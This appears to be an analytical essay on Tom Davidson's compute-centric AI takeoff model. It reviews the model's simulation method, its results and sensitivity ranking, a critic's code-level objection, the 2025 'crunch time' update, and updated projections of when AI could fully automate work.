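For most inputs, Davidson chose a best guess, a "conservative" value that slows takeoff and an "aggressive" value that speeds it up. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With a best guess of 100 and limits of 10 and 10,000, for example, a quarter of the draws would fall between 10 and 32, and another quarter between 1,000 and 10,000. The full-automation requirement comes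 from the Bio Anchors distribution, raised by one OOM.

Drawing each input separately would produce unlikely combinations, such as a boom in software research alongside stagnant spending on chips, so Davidson linked the inputs. If one kind of AI investment grows quickly in a run, the others usually do too. A high requirement tends to come with a wide effective FLOP gap and slower growth in investment. He thinks he made these links too strong, which exaggerates the extreme results, although the fixed limits on each input make them less extreme.

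The last step removes draws that contradict what AI could do when he wrote. If a draw implies that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of research on AI software and hardware, the simulation keeps that draw's requirement and resamples the other inputs.

That check needs thresholds for shares below 20%. The model's code sets them as multiples of the gap, and interpolates between them.

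| Share of tasks | Distance below the full-automation requirement | Threshold with a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ |
| 50% | 0.57 × gap | 10³³·⁷ |
| 20% | 1 × gap | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.21 × gap | 10³¹·¹ |
| 5% | 1.36 × gap | 10³⁰·⁶ |
| 0% | 1.5 × gap | 10³⁰ |

A draw with a requirement of 10³⁰ and a gap of 4 OOMs has a 1% threshold of about 10²⁴·¹. It fails because the largest known run in 2022 had already reached 10²⁴·⁵. With a gap of 3 OOMs, the threshold is 10²⁵·⁶ and the draw passes this part of the check. Draws with low requirements therefore pass only if their gaps are narrow, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

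### What the simulations give

Davidson ran the whole exercise twice, the second time with a distribution of requirements whose median is about 10³¹ instead of 10³⁶.

| Percentile | Full automation, main run | Takeoff, main run | Full automation, lower requirements | Takeoff, lower requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 years | 2027.0 | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 years | 2028.6 | 0.7 years |
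| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 years | 2033.7 | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 years | 2044.1 | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054.9 | 6.1 years |

The takeoff columns count only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. Each column is ranked separately, so a row doesn't describe a single simulated future. (Davidson's text gives about 11 years for the 90th percentile of takeoff in the main run, but his table gives 12.5.) *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives different medians (2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff), perhaps from another version of the inputs, but the differences are tiny compared with the spread.

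The median takeoff takes about 3 years, compared with 5 years in the best-guess run. Davidson attributes roughly one year of the difference to the narrower gaps that remain after the check, and another to draws in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work. If takeoff is instead measured from when AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks to when it can automate 100%, the median is 4.3 years because the period starts earlier.

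Davidson adjusted these results to make his own forecast. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a jump, and generally lengthened takeoff by about 30% because the model leaves out delays. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.3, 3 and 20 years. The median hardly changes, but the range is much wider, which is reasonable given how many of the model's inputs are guesses.

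### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs, Davidson moved each from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. The ones that changed takeoff speed most were, in order:

1. the full-automation requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much research effort goes to waste when more researchers work at once
4. the return to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
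6. how far the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how much extra runtime compute can replace training compute

The requirement comes first because it affects takeoff in two ways. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and AI reaches that gap while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap just by raising that share.

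This ranking depends on the ranges Davidson chose, since an input with a wider range can change the result more. It also misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. The third input, the penalty on parallel research, is less prominent but can still matter a lot. A reviewer who argued for a far heavier penalty changed the setting from 0.7 to 0.1, which added about five years to the best-guess date.

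### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

A wider gap brings full automation sooner in the model because it lowers the earlier thresholds while the full-automation requirement stays fixed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three, so takeoff starts about five years later. For example, a takeoff from 20% automation in 2039 to 100% in 2044 would instead run from 2044 to 2047.

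The start moves so far because wake-up in the code comes when AI can automate 6% of tasks, and the effective compute needed for that depends on the gap. With a requirement of 10³⁶, the 6% threshold is at 10²⁸ for a gap of 6 OOMs and at 10³³·³ for a gap of 2 OOMs. With the narrower gap, investment therefore stays low and AI does little research until effective compute is more than 5 OOMs higher than with the wider one.

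A wider gap also softens the effect of a higher requirement, as Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors shows.

| Requirement | Gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays the Bio Anchors date by 19 years but the Full Takeoff Model date by only 12. The dates in the last column seem to leave out the option of thinking for longer at runtime. Including that option brings the best guess forward by about five years, which probably explains why the interactive version gives a best guess of about 2040 instead of 2044.

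### The criticism of this result

A critic who read the model's code objected that the easy thresholds shouldn't depend on the hard ones. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as she had thought, but keeps her estimate for the easiest 20%. She raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, which keeps the 20% threshold at 10³². But the code puts the 6% threshold below the requirement by 1.33 times the gap, so that threshold falls from 10³⁰·⁷ to 10²⁹·⁷. Her revision about the hardest tasks therefore makes wake-up come about two and a half years sooner.

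The critic rewrote the code so that thresholds below 20% were fixed fractions of the 20% threshold. With that change, the forecaster's new belief does not alter the date of wake-up, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

In a second example, a single new technique takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, so both thresholds are at about 10³². The original code delays wake-up by three years and brings full automation forward by just over a year, while the rewritten code does not change the wake-up date and brings full automation forward by 3.4 years. Here a narrower gap brings full automation forward because the forecaster has held the 20% threshold fixed and lowered the requirement for full automation.

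According to the critic, Davidson responded to a draft of the criticism by saying that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they probably bunch together below 20% too. That is a sensible default when a forecaster knows nothing else, but it doesn't cover the second example, where a discovery affects only the hard tasks. Davidson also writes in his report that he expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the gap, but the code makes that distance 1.9 OOMs when the gap is 4.

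The critic's broader objection is that changing one input alone may not describe anything that could happen in the world, because whatever makes the gap wide might also affect other inputs. For example, if AI is hard to fit into existing jobs, human tasks could hold back research more, and employers might be unwilling to pay for long reasoning at runtime. The critic set the gap to 7 OOMs, made human tasks a tighter bottleneck and removed the option of extra runtime compute. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, even though the requirement was the same.

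The same objection applies to Davidson's claim that takeoff can't last more than ten years unless the requirement is very high, about 10³⁸ or more. He argues that AI already improves quickly and will improve faster once it can do a fifth of all work, so ten more years would bring enormous progress. The critic describes a world where AI automates the easy tasks, but developers run short of good data for the rest and lose investors. The model doesn't include data shortages or investors pulling out, so it can't show that such a world is unlikely.

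Davidson's reasoning about direction holds if everything else stays the same, but the ratio of two years to three comes from his code. That ratio is also probably out of date, because much of the effect comes from an earlier wake-up among investors, and investment has already surged regardless of the size of the gap.

### Starting from the largest known run

The earlier sections supply enough to replace the model's starting point with a recent one. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP in mid-2025. Its effective compute in 2020-FLOP depends on how fast software efficiency has grown over the five years since 2020:

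- A doubling every 2.5 years makes each FLOP worth 4, for a total of 2 × 10²⁷.
- Growth of 3x a year makes each FLOP worth 243, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹.
- Growth of 6x a year makes each FLOP worth 7,776, for a total of 3.9 × 10³⁰.

In the projection, spending on the largest run grows 2.4x a year and FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, the central rates from the earlier sections. Together they raise physical compute 3.4x, or 0.53 OOMs, a year. Software adds 0.12, 0.48 or 0.78 OOMs a year. With 3x software growth (0.48 OOMs), for example, effective compute grows by 1.01 OOMs a year. It starts 2.9 OOMs below 10³², so it reaches 10³² in 2.9 years.

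| Software growth | OOMs below 10³² in mid-2025 | Growth in effective compute, OOMs a year | Reaches 10³² | Reaches 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 4.7 | 0.65 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 3x a year | 2.9 | 1.01 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 6x a year | 1.4 | 1.31 | 2026 | 2029 |

The software rate has such a large effect because it affects both the starting point and the growth. The dates in the first and last rows are six years apart at 10³² and nine years apart at 10³⁶. Spending matters less. In the middle row, lowering spending growth from 2.4x to 1.8x delays the last date by only a year, to 2033.

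These dates assume that AI doesn't help with research and that spending has no ceiling. A ceiling would probably change them little. If growth in world spending slowed to Davidson's 22%, and the largest run could use at most 3% of the world's compute, the limit would take effect in 2031 and delay the middle row's last date by about five months.

The table also tests Davidson's best guesses. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 4 OOMs, the code sets the share of tasks AI can readily perform to 0% until effective compute reaches 10³⁰. If software efficiency grew 3x a year, Grok 4 was at 10²⁹·¹ and could readily perform no tasks, which is hard to believe because people were paying to use it. With 6x growth a year, it could readily perform about 5% of tasks, which is plausible. A forecaster who prefers 3x has to lower the requirement or widen the gap.

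### The "crunch time" update

An early 2025 update to Davidson's model lowers the requirement. The update is called "crunch time", after the period between wake-up and full automation. It makes two changes, each of which brings the date forward from about 2040.

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and software | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
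| Both | Late 2028 |

The first change uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew 4x to 5x a year and software efficiency about 3x, so effective compute grew about 12x a year. Investors have clearly woken up, so the fair comparison is with growth after wake-up in Davidson's simple model, which is 0.7 OOMs a year, or 5x, and later 0.4 OOMs, or 2.5x. The original interactive model also had growth of about 2.5x, but that figure describes the years before wake-up, so comparing 12x with it would exaggerate how much faster growth has been than Davidson expected.

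The second change starts from what AI could do in late 2024. The update estimates that the best systems then could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had an effective compute of about 10²⁷. On Davidson's figures for the gap and the thresholds below it, going from 1% to 100% takes about 6 OOMs. Starting from 2.5% takes about 5.3, which puts the requirement for 100% at 2 × 10³² instead of 10³⁶.

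The 2.5% is a judgement within a range of 1% to 10%. The author supports it with tests by METR, in which models from late 2024 matched what human researchers achieved in about four hours on research engineering tasks. Wages provide another rough check. If a researcher earns $500,000 a year, AI that does 1% of the work is worth about $420 a month, and many laboratories would have paid that. Starting from 1% raises the requirement only to 5 × 10³², so the share matters little. The assumed 6 OOMs matter much more, since the update's conservative scenario uses 8 OOMs and gets a requirement of 10³⁵.

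The headline date of around 2030 is an average of three scenarios. Full automation comes in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and in 2035 in the conservative one. All three assume that AI contributes little to research until the final year.

There are three problems with the update:

- **It mixes two kinds of task.** The 2.5% is a share of AI research, but the update treats the result as the requirement for the whole economy. If the research thresholds are 1 OOM lower than the general ones, as in the earlier example, the requirement for the economy should be about 2 × 10³³, which adds roughly a year at recent growth rates.
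- **Its base year is 2022.** If software efficiency tripled in each of the two years before that, 2 × 10³² is 1.8 × 10³³ in 2020-FLOP. Anyone who compares the update's requirement directly with the 2020-FLOP figures above will expect full automation about a year too early.
- **It may have entered growth rates in the wrong form.** The author wanted spending to grow 2.5x a year and entered 1.5, meaning 150%. The original setting for the largest run's share after wake-up was 1.1, and Davidson describes that growth as a tripling. This fits an instantaneous rate, since e^1.1 is 3.0. If the model reads all its rates that way, 1.5 means growth of 4.5x, and the dates of 2034 and 2028 are too early. The three scenarios come from separate spreadsheets, so this wouldn't affect them.

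It was unclear earlier whether the share triples each year or grows at 72%. The 1.1 also suggests that the simulation uses the tripling.

Events since then fit the central scenario fairly well. In that scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, and Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Leading work under supervision is a lower standard than automating it, so the share AI can automate could be well under 20%. The aggressive scenario has full automation by the end of 2026, which nothing in the evidence supports. The update also forecast that data centres for training frontier models would cost about $10 billion in 2027, and its author later agreed that they would cost more.

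### Fixing today's share instead of the requirement

The update's method needs neither the 2020 requirement nor a base year. If AI could readily perform exactly 20% of tasks at some date, full automation was one gap away. With the thresholds in Davidson's code, the distance was 1.47 gaps if AI could perform 1%. So if the share in mid-2025 was between 1% and 20%, a gap of 4 OOMs puts full automation 4 to 5.9 OOMs above Grok 4. Dividing by the growth rates from the earlier projection gives the following dates.

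| Gap | OOMs left in mid-2025 | 0.65 OOMs a year | 1.01 OOMs a year | 1.31 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2–2.9 | 2028–2030 | 2027–2028 | 2027 |
| 4 OOMs | 4–5.9 | 2031–2034 | 2029–2031 | 2028–2030 |
| 6 OOMs | 6–8.8 | 2034–2039 | 2031–2034 | 2030–2032 |

In this table, a wider gap makes full automation come later, whereas in Davidson's result it came sooner. Davidson held the compute required for full automation fixed, so widening the gap lowered the thresholds for easier tasks. The table holds AI's present ability fixed instead, and a wider gap raises the requirement. This approach is better now because we can observe what AI does today, but not how much compute AGI would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

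The dates are still sensitive to assumptions. They leave out feedback from automation, which would bring them forward, and any slowdown in compute, which would push them back. They also rely on the code's assumption that AI moves through the first 20% of tasks quickly. If the distance from 1% to 20% is as large as the gap, as Davidson suspects, AI that started at 1% with a gap of 4 OOMs had 8 OOMs left. At 1.01 OOMs a year, the date becomes 2033 instead of 2031.

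### Faster and slower forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's models for AI 2027 did, whereas the "crunch time" update moved Davidson's dates earlier. The later date comes in large part from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

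The same feedback shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5 in Davidson's best-guess run. The revision fits Anthropic's report that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A forecast of an early date therefore deserves less confidence if it depends on strong feedback at low levels of automation than if it depends only on growth in compute and software.

An early user's run of Davidson's model shows how much the choice of inputs can bring the date forward. With a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹, a gap of 2 OOMs and twice the best-guess return to software research, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with explosive growth in mid-2028. The 2026 figure is fairly close to Anthropic's 26%, but the two measure different things, and the rest of the projection is still in the future.

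At the slow end, Bio Anchors has a median of 2053, and a fifth of Davidson's main simulations reach full automation only after 2070. The conservative scenario in the "crunch time" update assumes that growth in both training compute and software efficiency falls to 1.5x a year, and it arrives at 2035. If OpenAI's compute grows as slowly as the company projects, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete one-month software tasks half the time only in 2033. Automating the whole economy is much harder than that.

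Dates around 2050 now require growth in effective compute to slow greatly. Suppose the gap is 6 OOMs and AI could perform only 1% of tasks in mid-2025, which leaves 8.8 OOMs to go. To take until 2050, effective compute would have to grow by an average of 0.36 OOMs a year, about a third of the recent rate. That could happen if spending grew only 22% a year, FLOP per dollar kept doubling every two years, and software efficiency doubled every two and a half. None of those rates is absurd over 25 years, but all three would have to hold on average, and AI would have to do little to speed up research.

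### Which assumptions of 2023 have failed

Davidson's assumption about the software rate was the most clearly wrong. He assumed a doubling every two and a half years, although elsewhere in the same summary he says that software for AI was already doubling roughly every year. He estimated that a more aggressive rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Later estimates have a central range of 3x to 6x a year, which is faster than even one doubling a year.

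The assumption that investment surges only after wake-up has also proved wrong, since spending surged while AI revenue was still far below the $3 trillion a year he associated with wake-up. FLOP per dollar has risen faster than his starting rate too, without first requiring the gradual build-up of research spending in his model.

The assumption that the largest run's share of the world's compute triples each year seems to have been too fast, because known runs give little sign of it. Someone who updates only the inputs that were too slow will get dates that are too early.

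The rule for rejecting draws also needs replacing. It assumes AI can readily automate at most 1% of the economy and 5% of AI research, and current systems may well exceed both limits. A new version should also reject draws in which AI can still do almost nothing, such as one that combines Davidson's best guesses with software growth of 3x a year.

It should also drop simulations whose predicted dates have already passed. In the run with lower requirements, a tenth of the simulations reach full automation by the start of 2027. Removing only those moves the median from late 2033 to about 2035.

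Davidson's judgement about the near future has held up better than his growth rates. He thought 10²⁷ effective FLOP would not be enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Grok 4 passed that level in 2025 even on the slowest estimate of software progress, and there is little sign that it could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work.
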